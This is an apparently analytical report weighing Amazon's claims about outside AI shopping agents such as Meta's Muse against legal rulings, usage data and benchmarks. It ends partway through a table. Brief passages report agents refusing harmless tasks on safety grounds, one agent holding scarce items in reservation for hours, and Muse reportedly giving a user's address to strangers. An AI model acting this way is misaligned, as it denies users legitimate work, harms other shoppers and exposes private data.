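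Meta could reasonably reply that each user gets a separate virtual machine, and that Muse goes to Amazon because that user told it to. Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, about a company that offered video recording as an online service. The copies were stored on the company's equipment, but the court held that customers made them, because customers pressed the button. By the same logic, a Muse user who asks for toilet paper is the one who visits Amazon, whoever owns the computer. Goldman contrasts this with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. RMG lost even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, with continuing help from RMG.

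He concludes that an agent's maker becomes legally responsible if it does enough to help its users, and that nobody yet knows how much is enough. Muse is probably closer to that threshold than Comet, because Meta supplies the computer as well as the instructions, and Muse can go on working after its user has closed the app. The appeals judges noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Muse can't either, since its user must give it a task and approve any purchase, but it does more on its own between those steps.

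If a court found that Meta was accessing Amazon's computers, Meta would struggle to show that it had authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which Amazon relied on against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit found Power Ventures liable because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a formal demand to stop and put up technical blocks, even though its users had consented. Amazon has asked Meta to remove the store and has blocked Muse, so any further visits would look similar, and the customers' consent would not be a defence.

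If a court found instead that the user does the accessing, Amazon would have to enforce its rules against its customers. The popup is addressed to them, and the terms allow Amazon to close their accounts. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring computer-access claims against users, and the ruling does not settle that question. Amazon seems unlikely to sue customers for shopping through an agent, but the threat of losing an account with years of orders in it might deter them from using one.

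Amazon might also try a contract claim against Meta. The Agent Terms apply to anyone who uses Amazon's services and will "allow, enable, or cause" an agent to visit them, which seems to describe Meta. But Amazon would first have to show that Meta had agreed to those terms, and an agent's maker does not obviously agree to them when its customers use the agent to shop.

Amazon can block Muse even if all of these claims fail. Chesney's injunction would have made Perplexity keep its agent out. The appeals court lifted that injunction but did not order Amazon to let any agent in. For now, a store in Amazon's position may refuse a customer's agent by technical means, and Meta would have to rely on some other law to stop it.

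## How many people buy through outside agents

Jassy's first premise, that few customers are doing "much shopping this way yet", has two vague words in it. "Few" is about people and "much" is about how much they buy, and in the remarks that reporters quoted he gave no number for either. Millions of people could have a shopping agent while agents accounted for a trivial share of what anyone bought. Whether he was right therefore depends on what one counts, and there are at least four candidates:

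- *Set-ups*: people who install an agent and create an account. The agent's maker counts these.
- *Product questions*: people who ask an AI tool about something they might buy. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from surveys.
- *Referrals*: visits in which an AI tool sends a person to a store. Companies that measure web traffic count these.
- *Completed purchases*: orders that the agent itself places. Stores and payment companies can count these if they can tell an agent from a person.

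Completed purchases are the measure closest to Jassy's claim, but they are also the hardest to count, and much of the published data measures something else.

### What Zuckerberg reported

On 21 October, eight days before Jassy spoke, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since its release on 8 September. A quarter of them used it every day, and shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Zuckerberg also said that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than expected.

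Zuckerberg also said that Plaid, which links payment apps to bank accounts, had not seen such activity from any other service using its connector, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Both anecdotes suggest that Muse's users are buying things, but neither includes an amount, and Zuckerberg had a strong incentive to pick the most flattering ones.

The share of Muse users who shop is the most useful figure for testing Jassy's premise, but also the least clear. Herrera writes that more than a quarter of "the people using the agent" engage in shopping. Сизов describes the figure as a share of "engaged" users, which sounds like a smaller group than everyone who ever set Muse up. "Engaging in shopping" could also include someone who asked Muse to compare two vacuum cleaners and bought neither.

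### How much money that could be

If a quarter of the 10 million set-ups led to a purchase, that would be 2.5 million shoppers. If each bought once, for $200, they would have spent $500 million through Muse. That is about 0.4% of the $112.9 billion in sales Amazon reported in North America from July to September.

Two of these assumptions probably make the estimate too high, because the quarter may not apply to everyone who set Muse up and some people who "engaged in shopping" may not have bought anything. The other two probably make it too low, because some people will have bought more than once and the average purchase was above $200.

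The periods don't match either. Zuckerberg's figures cover about six weeks, nearly half of which fell after Amazon's quarter ended. At the quarter's average daily rate, Amazon's North American sales over 43 days would be about $53 billion, and Muse's share of that is roughly double its share of the full quarter's sales. The table shows both comparisons under different values for the most important assumptions.

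| Assumption | Shoppers | Spending | Share of Amazon's quarter | Share of 43 days at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of daily users buy once | 625,000 | $125 million | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| A quarter of all set-ups buy once | 2.5 million | $500 million | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| A quarter of all set-ups buy twice | 2.5 million | $1 billion | 0.9% | 1.9% |

In the first row, "engaged" means people who use Muse daily. This interpretation is a guess, but it fits Sensor Tower's estimate that only 30% of new users came back a week later.

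Amazon's sales figure is an imperfect basis for comparison with Muse. When an independent seller makes a sale in Amazon's store, Amazon counts its commission and fees as revenue, not the price of the goods. Shoppers therefore spend much more than $112.9 billion there, which makes Muse's share smaller. The quarter also didn't include Prime Day, which lowered Amazon's sales. Some of what people buy through Muse, such as travel, they probably would never have bought on Amazon.

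Muse is still far smaller than Amazon after these corrections, but they affect whether "few" is accurate. Two and a half million customers is a lot for an app six weeks old, though far fewer than the 400 million people who Amazon says used Alexa for Shopping in a year.

### Asking AI, and clicking through to a store

Many more people ask AI about products than let it buy them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The second figure measures trust, not how many people have let AI buy something. Still, it is far higher than the share of people who can have bought anything through Muse, which is below 1% of the population of the United States and Canada even on the generous estimate. If the survey is right, distrust explains why most people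 don't buy through agents, but many others would be willing to and haven't yet.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits from AI tools to American retail sites on Cyber Monday, 30 November, rose 91% from a year earlier. These visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources, such as social media, email and paid search, compared with 17% more likely on Cyber Monday 2025. They also brought in 103% more revenue per visit. Adobe's holiday data cover more than a trillion visits to retail sites, so sampling error is not a major concern.

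Adobe measures AI traffic by consumers clicking on a link, so these figures count referrals rather than visits by shopping agents, though the phrase "AI traffic" could cover both. Referrals are compatible with Jassy's premise, since the shopper ends up "coming to a retailer directly". An agent such as Muse opens the store's pages itself, so it would probably look like ordinary traffic in this kind of data, if the store let it in at all.

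The higher conversion rate also doesn't mean that AI persuades people to buy, because a person who has spent ten minutes narrowing down air fryers in a chat is probably closer to a purchase than one who tapped an advertisement out of curiosity. The size of the advantage also depends on the store's other visitors. Adobe had put the advantage at 90% in September, according to *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). The figure was lower on Cyber Monday, perhaps because nearly everybody who visits a store that day has come for a deal.

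Even referrals are a small part of online retail. Wahba cites the consultancy Bain, which analyzed Similarweb's web-traffic data and found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' visits. If the share were 1%, and each of those visits brought in 103% more revenue than other visits, AI referrals would produce about 2% of online revenue, or around $310 million on Cyber Monday. This is a rough upper estimate, because it combines two companies' measurements and the share may have differed that day.

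### Orders that agents placed

Payment companies have better evidence on completed purchases. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, according to a New York Times report that Landymore (2026) cites in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That equals about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

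Agents' share is about the same when measured against shopping alone, which is a slightly fairer comparison because Stripe's total also includes software subscriptions and other things that nobody would send a shopping agent to buy. By Adobe's count, Americans spent $41.5 billion online over those four days, and $20 million is about 0.05% of that too. Stripe doesn't see every order that agents place, but even if it saw only a tenth of their spending, agents would account for only about 0.5% of online spending.

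The Stripe figure can also be used to check the estimate for Muse, which pays through Stripe's wallet. Twenty million dollars over four days is $5 million a day. At that rate, purchases over six weeks would total about $215 million, less than half of the estimated $500 million. The $20 million also includes purchases by other companies' agents and covers some of the busiest shopping days of the year, when Muse had been out for longer. Unless a large part of Muse's purchases bypass Stripe, the total for its first six weeks was probably closer to the $125 million in the first row of the table.

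A second dataset, Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), gives more detail about what agents buy. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts an order as agentic only if an agent did everything from finding the product to paying. It counts AI referrals and purchases that AI merely influenced separately. This is the right definition for testing Jassy's premise.

On Forter's network of merchants, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week ending 29 November. Grok, xAI's assistant, placed 19%, and ChatGPT's checkout placed 18%. The average order through Muse since the start of September was $229, which supports Zuckerberg's claim of more than $200. But 72% of all agents' orders were below $200. A few expensive orders raise the average, and travel bookings averaged $509.

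At the holiday average of $218 per agent order, Stripe's $20 million in four days would be about 92,000 orders, which is a very small market.

Forter also reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders during the holiday week as in the peak season of 2025. Shopify's agent sales were only 3.3 times those of last Black Friday, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026), which notes that nobody has put a dollar amount on them. The two companies cover different merchants, and one counts orders while the other counts sales, so both could be right. But a multiple means little without the starting number. If agents placed 50 orders on a network last year, they would need to place fewer than 10,000 this year for it to report a multiple of 197.

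The growth within the autumn is more informative, because it covers the period when Jassy was speaking. Agents' orders on Forter's network at the end of November were 16 times their level in the first week of September. The holiday season and the arrival of Muse each explain part of that increase, so it would be a mistake to project the same rate forward. The growth is still a reason to take Jassy's "yet" seriously. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agents "a pretty small slice of the business overall" but said that the people who use them seem to be coming back. Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, looked at the same weekend and called the growth "definitely disappointing". They disagree mostly about what to expect from a product less than three months old.

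### Whether Amazon's block explains the low numbers

Amazon's block may have kept these numbers low. For 31 of the 43 days covered by Zuckerberg's figures, Muse's users couldn't use it to shop on Amazon, one of the most popular stores in the country.

Some stores let outside agents in. Herrera lists Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy among Muse's partners, and Target lets people buy from it in ChatGPT. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of its sales, according to Wahba. Michael Bender, who runs the department store chain Kohl's, had said much the same in October, though he added that shoppers who came through agents spent more than average. Neither company has Amazon's motive to play agents down, and both executives told investors they wanted to be ready for more of this business.

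This is a good reply, but the block could also reduce purchases at other stores. Someone who hears that Muse can't shop at Amazon may decide not to use it anywhere. Other retailers may also be turning agents away without meaning to. Forter warns merchants that Muse and similar agents look like the automated traffic that anti-bot rules are meant to stop.

Even without Amazon's block, agents would probably have accounted for less than 1% of what Americans spent online over the Black Friday weekend. If Stripe saw only half of the orders that agents placed, and the block halved the total, agents would otherwise have placed $80 million of orders, or about 0.2% of online spending. Reaching 1% would have required orders worth about 20 times what Stripe recorded, and a block by one store, even Amazon, is unlikely to have suppressed that much.

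Agents' orders elsewhere rose sharply just as the block began. In the week of 21 September, when Forter first detected Muse, agents' orders on its network were 229% higher than a month earlier. Some of these orders may have come from people whom Amazon had just turned away. But Muse was only two weeks old and gaining users very quickly, so orders would probably have jumped anyway.

Jassy's first premise therefore holds up for online shopping as a whole, including at stores that have no dispute with Meta. It would be much weaker as a claim about Amazon's own customers. Few of them could shop there through Muse in October, even if they wanted to, because Amazon had stopped them.

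## Whether outside agents are worse or less convenient than the store

Few people buy through outside agents, but that alone doesn't show the agents are bad. Jassy's second premise is that the experience is "still not great" and is no more convenient than going to the retailer, either to research a product or to order it in one click. An agent could be less convenient than one-click ordering but still more convenient than the retailer's site for researching a product.

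"Experience" is also too broad to test as a whole. It includes the choice of product, the accuracy of the price and delivery date, the time and number of steps a purchase takes, knowledge of what the customer bought before, returns, and the safety of the customer's account and money. Journalists and researchers have tested several of these, but mostly without comparing using an agent with shopping for oneself, which is the comparison Jassy made.

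### Reordering a familiar product

On 17 November, at a conference run by the news outlet Semafor, Jassy gave another example of an easy purchase. He said a customer should be able to ask an app for her usual deodorant, and the app can buy it because it already has her past orders, address and payment details, according to Sina's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体* (2026). He was describing an app that works with the store, but the purchase is also a good test for an outside agent because the customer has already chosen the product. The table shows the least a customer would have to do.

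| | One-click reorder | First order through Muse | Later orders through Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | None | Connect the store account and a payment method | None |
| Say what to buy | Find the item among past orders | Send a message | Send a message |
| Confirm | Tap to order | Approve the purchase | Approve the purchase |

The last row can't get any shorter for now because, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Muse can therefore at best tie with the store on a repeat order. That would be enough to make Jassy right, since he said only that agents were no more convenient.

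The first order through an outside agent is slower because the user must connect her store account, as in PYMNTS's toilet paper test. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing the app. But a longtime Amazon customer has nothing to learn or connect when she shops at Amazon directly.

An agent should save more time on longer lists, because the customer can name ten items in one message instead of looking up each one. The saving depends on the agent reading the list correctly. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that were not on it. The article doesn't name the agent. The agent's message to Smith described the eggs as being in "the cart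 you checked out", which suggests that he had a chance to catch the mistake and missed it. Approving a purchase protects shoppers only if they read the order, and reading a long order uses up some of the time the agent saved.

Some repeat orders are harder to place than one for deodorant. In *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed*, Loosemore (2026) describes needing a new blade for a handsaw from a toolkit he had bought a few years earlier. He couldn't remember the brand or the type of saw, so he gave Instinct, a personal agent that competes with Muse, access to his email and asked it to identify the saw and buy the blade, which it did. One-click ordering wouldn't have helped him, because he didn't know which blade to order.

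Jassy complained in 2025 that outside agents had no shopping history. Access to a user's inbox can largely make up for this, since it may hold receipts from every store the person has used, while each store has records of only its own orders. But the user must let another company's software read their mail. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct for email, flights and daily tasks and finding it incredibly useful, but worrying about privacy.

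### Searching through many listings

Jassy's other comparison, with research, is less favourable to the store. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026), who collects vintage electronics, describes telling Muse to scan eBay twice a day for deals. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or not quite what he wanted. He then limited Muse to newly listed items that were new in box or in excellent condition and available to buy immediately. After that it "worked perfectly", and he estimates it replaced 30 minutes of searching a night.

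That is three and a half hours a week saved by sending a few messages. It is one enthusiast's estimate, and eBay's own saved searches could have done part of the job. But one-click ordering would not have helped him, because nearly all of his effort went into looking. He also stopped short of a purchase, and wrote that he didn't know how comfortable he was with letting AI make one. His week with Muse is much stronger evidence for using agents to research products than for using them to buy.

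An agent can also cause trouble for other people by repeating a task for hours. The RealReal, a store for second-hand luxury goods, lets a shopper reserve an item for 20 minutes. The Verge had Muse renew its reservations on ten products for hours without buying any, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026). Many of these goods are one of a kind, so nobody else could buy them in the meantime. The user loses nothing, so a store may rate the "experience" lower than the user does.

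### How often agents buy the right thing

The controlled test closest to Jassy's claim comes from Visa, the card company. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the customer. For the television, the customer had a list of needs, such as Dolby Vision, a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console, but mentioned only some of them unprompted. To succeed, the shopping agent had to find out the rest in a reasonable time and buy a product that met the customer's needs.

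The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. Agents from Google and Meta did best, at 82%. A Claude agent came third with 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. The failures included buying the wrong product and suggesting nothing suitable.

Roberts writes that each agent made 15 shopping trips, but none of these percentages is possible with 15 trips. They do fit 45 trips (37, 34 and 29 successes), so Visa probably ran 15 for each product. If so, only three purchases separate first place from third, and the order at the top could be luck. The gap between the best agents and the average is too large to be luck. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%, so shoppers should see fewer failures as good models become cheaper.

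A success rate of 57% is "not great", and even 82% is poor for something as expensive as a television. But Visa's results, as Roberts reports them, include no human shoppers, so they can't show that a shopper would do better by going to the store herself. People also buy televisions that turn out to lack a feature they needed, and they often don't know what they need until someone asks. In ordinary use, a shopper would also see Muse's choice before paying for it.

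Other benchmarks suggest that agents struggle mainly with complicated requests. *RealWorldShop* (2026) tests shopping agents in conversation. Their success rates range from 65% to 91% when the shopper clearly describes a single item, but fall to between 49% and 76% when she wants several things at once. Rates are similarly low when she overrides a preference or rejects a recommendation. *EComAgentBench* (2026) uses a real Amazon catalogue and splits the shopper's needs among her request, her profile and her answers to questions, so an agent that never looks at the profile or asks a question will miss part of what she wants.

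Agents do much worse when researchers send them to live websites and ask them to fill in every form. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. A person completed each task first. Software then blocked the agent's final request so that no order went through, and an AI judge compared the agent's work with the person's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

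Many agents failed because websites' bot defences blocked them. Others refused harmless requests on safety grounds or stopped before the last step. An agent that a website blocked could get the same failing mark as one that typed in the wrong address, so ClawBench's results fairly reflect what a user would have experienced but are a poor guide to the agents' ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cost an average of $7.51 per attempt, which would be far too much for ordering a pack of toilet paper if the shopper had to pay it.

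### What has improved since early 2026

ClawBench tested models from early 2026, and Visa published its results in November. The rise from 33% to 82% isn't evidence of progress, because Visa's agents had to buy three products, while ClawBench's had to complete 153 assorted errands. The agents with more advanced models did best in Visa's test, so newer models have probably helped with choosing products.

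The clearest change is in payment. In June the research firm Bernstein tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Walmart's assistant Sparky, and none could buy a carton of milk, according to Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (2026). Payment was the main weakness, but the assistants also often got prices wrong. Muse came out in September with Stripe's wallet. On 13 November, Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reported that OpenAI had launched a wallet for Dots, its personal agents, at first for a limited number of American subscribers.

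Jassy dismissed outside shopping agents two weeks before OpenAI announced that wallet. Reviewers already liked using Dots for other work. Voorhees (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Dots* that he set one up at launch and was using it more and more within days.

Bernstein's result is awkward for Jassy because two of the five failures were stores' own agents. Alexa and Sparky should have had the easiest job, with access to the customer's details and no bot defences to get past. A single test in June is weak evidence of how Alexa for Shopping performs now. But anyone who counts a failure to buy milk against outside agents has to count Alexa's failure against Amazon's agent too.

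Two 2025 projects, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, used simulated markets to look for biases in agents' choices and ways to manipulate them. AI companies have since replaced the models tested, so a bias found there may have shrunk or disappeared in Muse. Someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

### Prices, delivery dates and returns

A year before his October remarks, Jassy said outside agents often got prices and delivery estimates wrong. Bernstein's test supports him on prices as of June. Agents get prices wrong partly because many stores don't publish the full price on the pages an agent reads.

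de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tested the stores instead of the agents. They checked 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, against one request: a single item delivered to a New York address within ten days, returnable for 14 days, at no more than 25% above the displayed price. Their software could work out the full cost, including tax and shipping, at only 18 merchants. At 178 it read the pages and still couldn't, usually because of tax. At the remaining 134 it couldn't reach a verdict.

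The figure of 18 is probably too low. An AI model audited a sample of the verdicts on prices and other terms and agreed with only 57% of the failures. When it disagreed, it was often because the page did state the term. The software also never went as far as checkout, where most stores show the total. Human shoppers have the same problem, since they may not see a shipping fee until the last screen.

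An agent that can fill a basket may actually have the advantage here. To compare the true price of an air fryer at five stores, someone has to go through five checkouts and abandon four of them. Few people would bother, but Muse could do it while its user makes dinner. (This has its own cost to stores if, as at The RealReal, a basket holds stock that other people want.)

Delivery dates depend on the address, so an agent reading a store's public pages may see a vaguer estimate than a logged-in customer does. An agent that can use the customer's account should see the same date the customer sees. Jassy's complaint about delivery therefore applies mostly to agents that can't log in, and Amazon doesn't allow agents to log in to its store.

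The evidence on returns is thin, because these tests end at or before the purchase. A customer can presumably return an item in the usual way if the agent ordered it through her account. Who should pay is less clear when the store sent exactly what the agent ordered but the agent misunderstood her, a problem she avoids by ordering for herself. Roberts notes that liability for agents' rogue purchases remains unsettled.

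### Whether the account and the money are safe

In a Visa survey (2026), 56% of consumers were willing to let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than 40% would let one access their payment credentials.

Distrust also makes agents less convenient. Loosemore chose Instinct as the agent "I distrust least", and before he let it buy anything he set up a temporary virtual card linked to a pot of £20. This sensibly limited his possible loss, but he wouldn't have needed to do it at a store he already trusted. Muse's single-use card numbers provide some of this protection automatically, so the burden should lessen as people get used to such features.

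A spending limit protects only money. Landymore mentions a man who said Muse gave his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. If his account is accurate, this was worse than an unwanted delivery of eggs, and a refund couldn't undo it.

Agents may also be easier to manipulate than their users. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research in which manipulative page designs steered agents more readily than they steered people. An agent may respond to a countdown clock or an "only 2 left" notice that a person has learned to ignore. Going directly to a familiar store is therefore still safer, but shopping agents are new and little tested, so that advantage could narrow quickly.

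### What Walmart learned from selling inside ChatGPT

Walmart provides the best-known commercial test of whether shoppers want to buy without visiting the store. Starting in November 2025, it offered about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Shoppers using it were one-third as likely to buy as those who clicked through from ChatGPT to Walmart's website, according to Search Engine Land.

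Daniel Danker, who leads product and design at Walmart, called the experience "unsatisfying". He gave the figure to WIRED, which published it on 18 March 2026.

Instant Checkout had fewer steps than a visit to Walmart's site, but it sold less. Danker said this was because it handled one item at a time. Customers who wanted everything in one delivery feared that paying for each item separately would bring them five boxes, according to LLMBase. Those who did buy mainly chose vitamins, protein products and things expensive enough to qualify for free shipping, which people might reasonably buy separately. For a weekly shop, saving a click on each item doesn't make up for the lack of a basket.

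PPC Land describes the comparison as being between products sold inside the chatbot and products that required a click to Walmart's site. If the two groups contained different goods, that may explain some of the gap. The people who clicked through may also have been more determined to buy. A fair trial would have offered the same product to similar shoppers and randomly assigned them to one checkout or the other. A threefold gap is large enough that the chatbot checkout was probably partly responsible, but it is not a reliable measure of how much worse that checkout was.

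OpenAI then moved away from its general checkout towards purchases inside individual companies' apps within ChatGPT, and Walmart launched such an app, according to Shopifreaks' *Walmart makes a second attempt at shopping with OpenAI*. The app brings Sparky into the conversation, so Walmart still gets customers through ChatGPT but runs the sale itself. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) quotes Danker as saying that customers would get "the same personalized Walmart experience" wherever they started.

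This partly supports Jassy, because a retailer that had good reason to want the arrangement to work found that its own site sold better. It is weaker evidence about Muse. In Instant Checkout, the shopper still chose the product and confirmed the purchase, and the fault Danker described was in the checkout's design. An agent that operates a store's website can put several items in one basket, as Smith's agent did with his groceries and eggs.

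### Whether agents do better where stores let them in

Amazon's critics can object that Jassy is blaming agents for a problem Amazon created, because even a good agent will give a terrible experience at a store that blocks it. Amazon has blocked Muse since 20 September, and according to Sina's report of the Semafor event, some users of Instinct and Dots also had trouble when those agents tried to shop at Amazon. Amazon says it applies the same policy to all outside agents.

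The problem extends beyond Amazon. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two kinds of software that openly identified themselves to the home pages of 555 companies. Neither could read the page at 19% of all the sites and 29% of the retailers' sites. The day before, the researchers had looked closely at four large merchants, and three refused the software at their product or booking pages. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person present, could read the pages at all three.

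The study shows that an agent following Amazon's rule about identification would have a hard time at many other stores. The shopper would think her agent was bad at shopping. The study doesn't show that identifying itself is what gets an agent blocked, because the browser assistant, which didn't identify itself, also differed from the other software in other ways, and the researchers never sent unidentified software for comparison.

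Tests at cooperating stores generally went better. Loosemore bought his saw blade through Shopify's integration for agents, which he called "pretty slick". Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, tested both assistants in June with the delivery service Instacart. Both put together the order well, though one handled the checkout better and Instacart's integration still needed work. Bernstein's test, in which neither assistant could buy milk, took place within a few weeks of Schwartz's. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but an agreement with the store is a likely reason for the better result.

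These few purchases were made by people who write about technology, who may be more patient than most shoppers. They also involved little of the harder part of shopping, which is deciding what to buy. Loosemore needed one particular blade, and a grocery list leaves little to decide. In Visa's test, the agents often failed because they didn't find out what the shopper needed. A store's cooperation wouldn't fix that, and Walmart was disappointed even though it cooperated fully with OpenAI.

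Cooperation therefore seems to fix the problems of getting access to the store, seeing the right price and paying, but it helps much less with choosing a product. Choosing isn't a problem for the deodorant in Jassy's example, so an outside agent with Amazon's permission could probably order it about as easily as the customer could. Amazon could test this by giving one agent access for a random sample of willing customers, then comparing their wrong orders, returns and time spent with those of customers who shop for themselves.

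## Alexa for Shopping and its 400 million users

Jassy's third premise is that Alexa for Shopping already has a customer's orders, address and payment details, so it will be the main agent people use to shop at Amazon. He told investors that more than 400 million customers had used the assistant in 12 months, that interactions had grown 570% in a year, and that American users spent 50% more per order than other customers. These figures are good evidence that many people have tried the assistant, but much weaker evidence that it makes them buy more.

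### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

The assistant began as Rufus, a chatbot in Amazon's app and website that the company released as a test version in February 2024. Amazon opened it to more customers that July, just before Prime Day, and made over 50 technical upgrades in 2025, including memory, price tracking and automatic purchases, according to PPC Land. By then, Amazon had also launched Rufus in Britain, India, Canada and four European Union countries, according to Smith (2025) in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*.

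In May 2026, Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+ under the name Alexa for Shopping. Rufus had customers' shopping histories, and Alexa+ had what they had told their Echo speakers. In its launch post, Amazon gives the example of a parent who uses Alexa to plan a homemade volcano for a daughter's science fair. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies for the project "we talked about", and the app suggests materials for the volcano.

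If Alexa for Shopping has a lasting advantage, it more likely comes from Amazon's information or the assistant's place in the store than from the language model. Amazon lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the models behind Rufus, along with its own Nova and a custom model, and other companies can build on Claude too.

Amazon has published four user counts in a year, and they cover different periods.

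| Announced | Customers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250 million | 2025 so far |
| February 2026 | Over 300 million | All of 2025 |
| July 2026 | Over 350 million | Previous 12 months |
| October 2026 | Over 400 million | Previous 12 months |

The first count covers only about ten months, so comparing it with the last one exaggerates the growth. From calendar 2025 to the 12 months before the October call, the number of users grew by about a third.

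### What the assistant does

Customers can ask Alexa for Shopping to compare two espresso machines or check whether a pair of headphones has been on sale in the past 30 days. They can also photograph a handwritten shopping list and have the assistant add the items to their basket. On the day of the October call, Amazon updated its description of the assistant to say it can now handle more than 100 everyday actions. Customers can tell it to add products to a baby registry, skip the next delivery from Subscribe & Save (Amazon's service for recurring orders), track a refund or look into a charge they don't recognize.

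The assistant can also handle some or all of a purchase. A Scheduled Action can put pet food in the basket every month, but the customer still has to check out. With Auto-Buy, the customer might say "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less", and Amazon charges the default payment method when the price drops that low.

Unlike Muse, Auto-Buy doesn't need the user's approval for each purchase. The risk is small because the customer has already chosen the product and set a maximum price. Amazon's agent is more convenient for someone waiting for a price to drop, so Jassy has a good case on this point.

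Alexa for Shopping also keeps a profile of each customer, which can include family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. Customers can see and correct it by asking what the assistant knows about them. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant remembers conversations across the store, Echo devices, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Customers can review these conversations, but Amazon advises them not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want it used. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) notes that the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping this history.

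### What the 400 million figure counts

Amazon doesn't define "use" in its posts about the assistant. Someone who opens the chat window and asks for a comparison of vacuum cleaners has clearly used it, but other cases are less clear. Since May, customers have been able to type a question into Amazon's ordinary search bar, and the app passes it to Alexa for Shopping. Amazon also displays AI-written overviews above some search results, even if the customer didn't ask for one. If Amazon counts those, the 400 million could include people who don't know they used the assistant.

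The 400 million total almost certainly includes people who used Rufus, either in the United States before May or in other countries. Amazon offers the assistant under the name Alexa for Shopping to American customers, and the United States has only about 340 million people. Including Rufus users is reasonable, since Rufus is largely the same product, but it means the total isn't a count of people who used the assistant in its present form.

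The 400 million figure is also not comparable to the 10 million people who had set up Muse. Muse's count covers two countries and about six weeks, and each person had to install an app or open an account. Amazon shows its assistant to people already visiting its store, and a single question in a year might be enough to count someone as a user.

Amazon's yearly count of 400 million customers is compatible with very different levels of daily use. If each customer used the assistant on one day in the year, it would average about 1.1 million users a day, fewer than the 2.5 million daily users that Zuckerberg's figures imply for Muse. If each customer used it once a week, it would average about 57 million a day, far more than Muse.

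A monthly or daily count would narrow this down. In 2025 Amazon reported that Rufus's monthly users had grown 140% in a year, so it evidently tracks them, but it did not give the number. Daily use is probably well above one million, since many people must have used the assistant more than once. No outside agent comes close to its reach, which is an advantage even if most people use it only occasionally.

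### Interactions up 570%

An increase of 570% means that customers interacted with the assistant 6.7 times as much as a year earlier. Over roughly the same time, the number of users grew by at most 60% on any comparison in the table. The average user therefore interacted with it at least about four times as much.

Some of this is probably because people find the assistant useful and come back. But Amazon also gave customers more occasions to use it. Customers used to track a parcel by opening their list of orders, without a chatbot. If a customer now types "Where is my order?" into the search bar, that presumably counts as one interaction, and a follow-up question as another. Amazon hasn't said how many interactions lead to a purchase.

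The timing of Prime Day makes the growth more impressive. Similarweb found that use of Rufus jumps during the sale, which Amazon moved from the third quarter to the second this year in most large countries. If the 570% compares third quarters, the sale raised the earlier figure but mostly not the later one, so the percentage understates the growth. The move had the opposite effect on the second quarter, inflating the fivefold rise reported by the trade publication Retail Dive (2026). The change in Prime Day's timing therefore can't explain why growth sped up between the two quarters.

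### Why users might spend 50% more per order

Customers choose whether to use the assistant, and those who do may be making larger purchases anyway, so Jassy's third figure may not measure the assistant's effect on sales.

Suppose every Amazon order is either a large one of $90 or a small one of $30, and the assistant never changes what anyone buys. People ask it about purchases like a cordless drill, but not about the toothpaste they always get. Three-quarters of users' orders are then large, compared with a third of non-users' orders.

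| | Large orders ($90) | Small orders ($30) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3/4 | 1/4 | $75 |
| Non-users | 1/3 | 2/3 | $50 |

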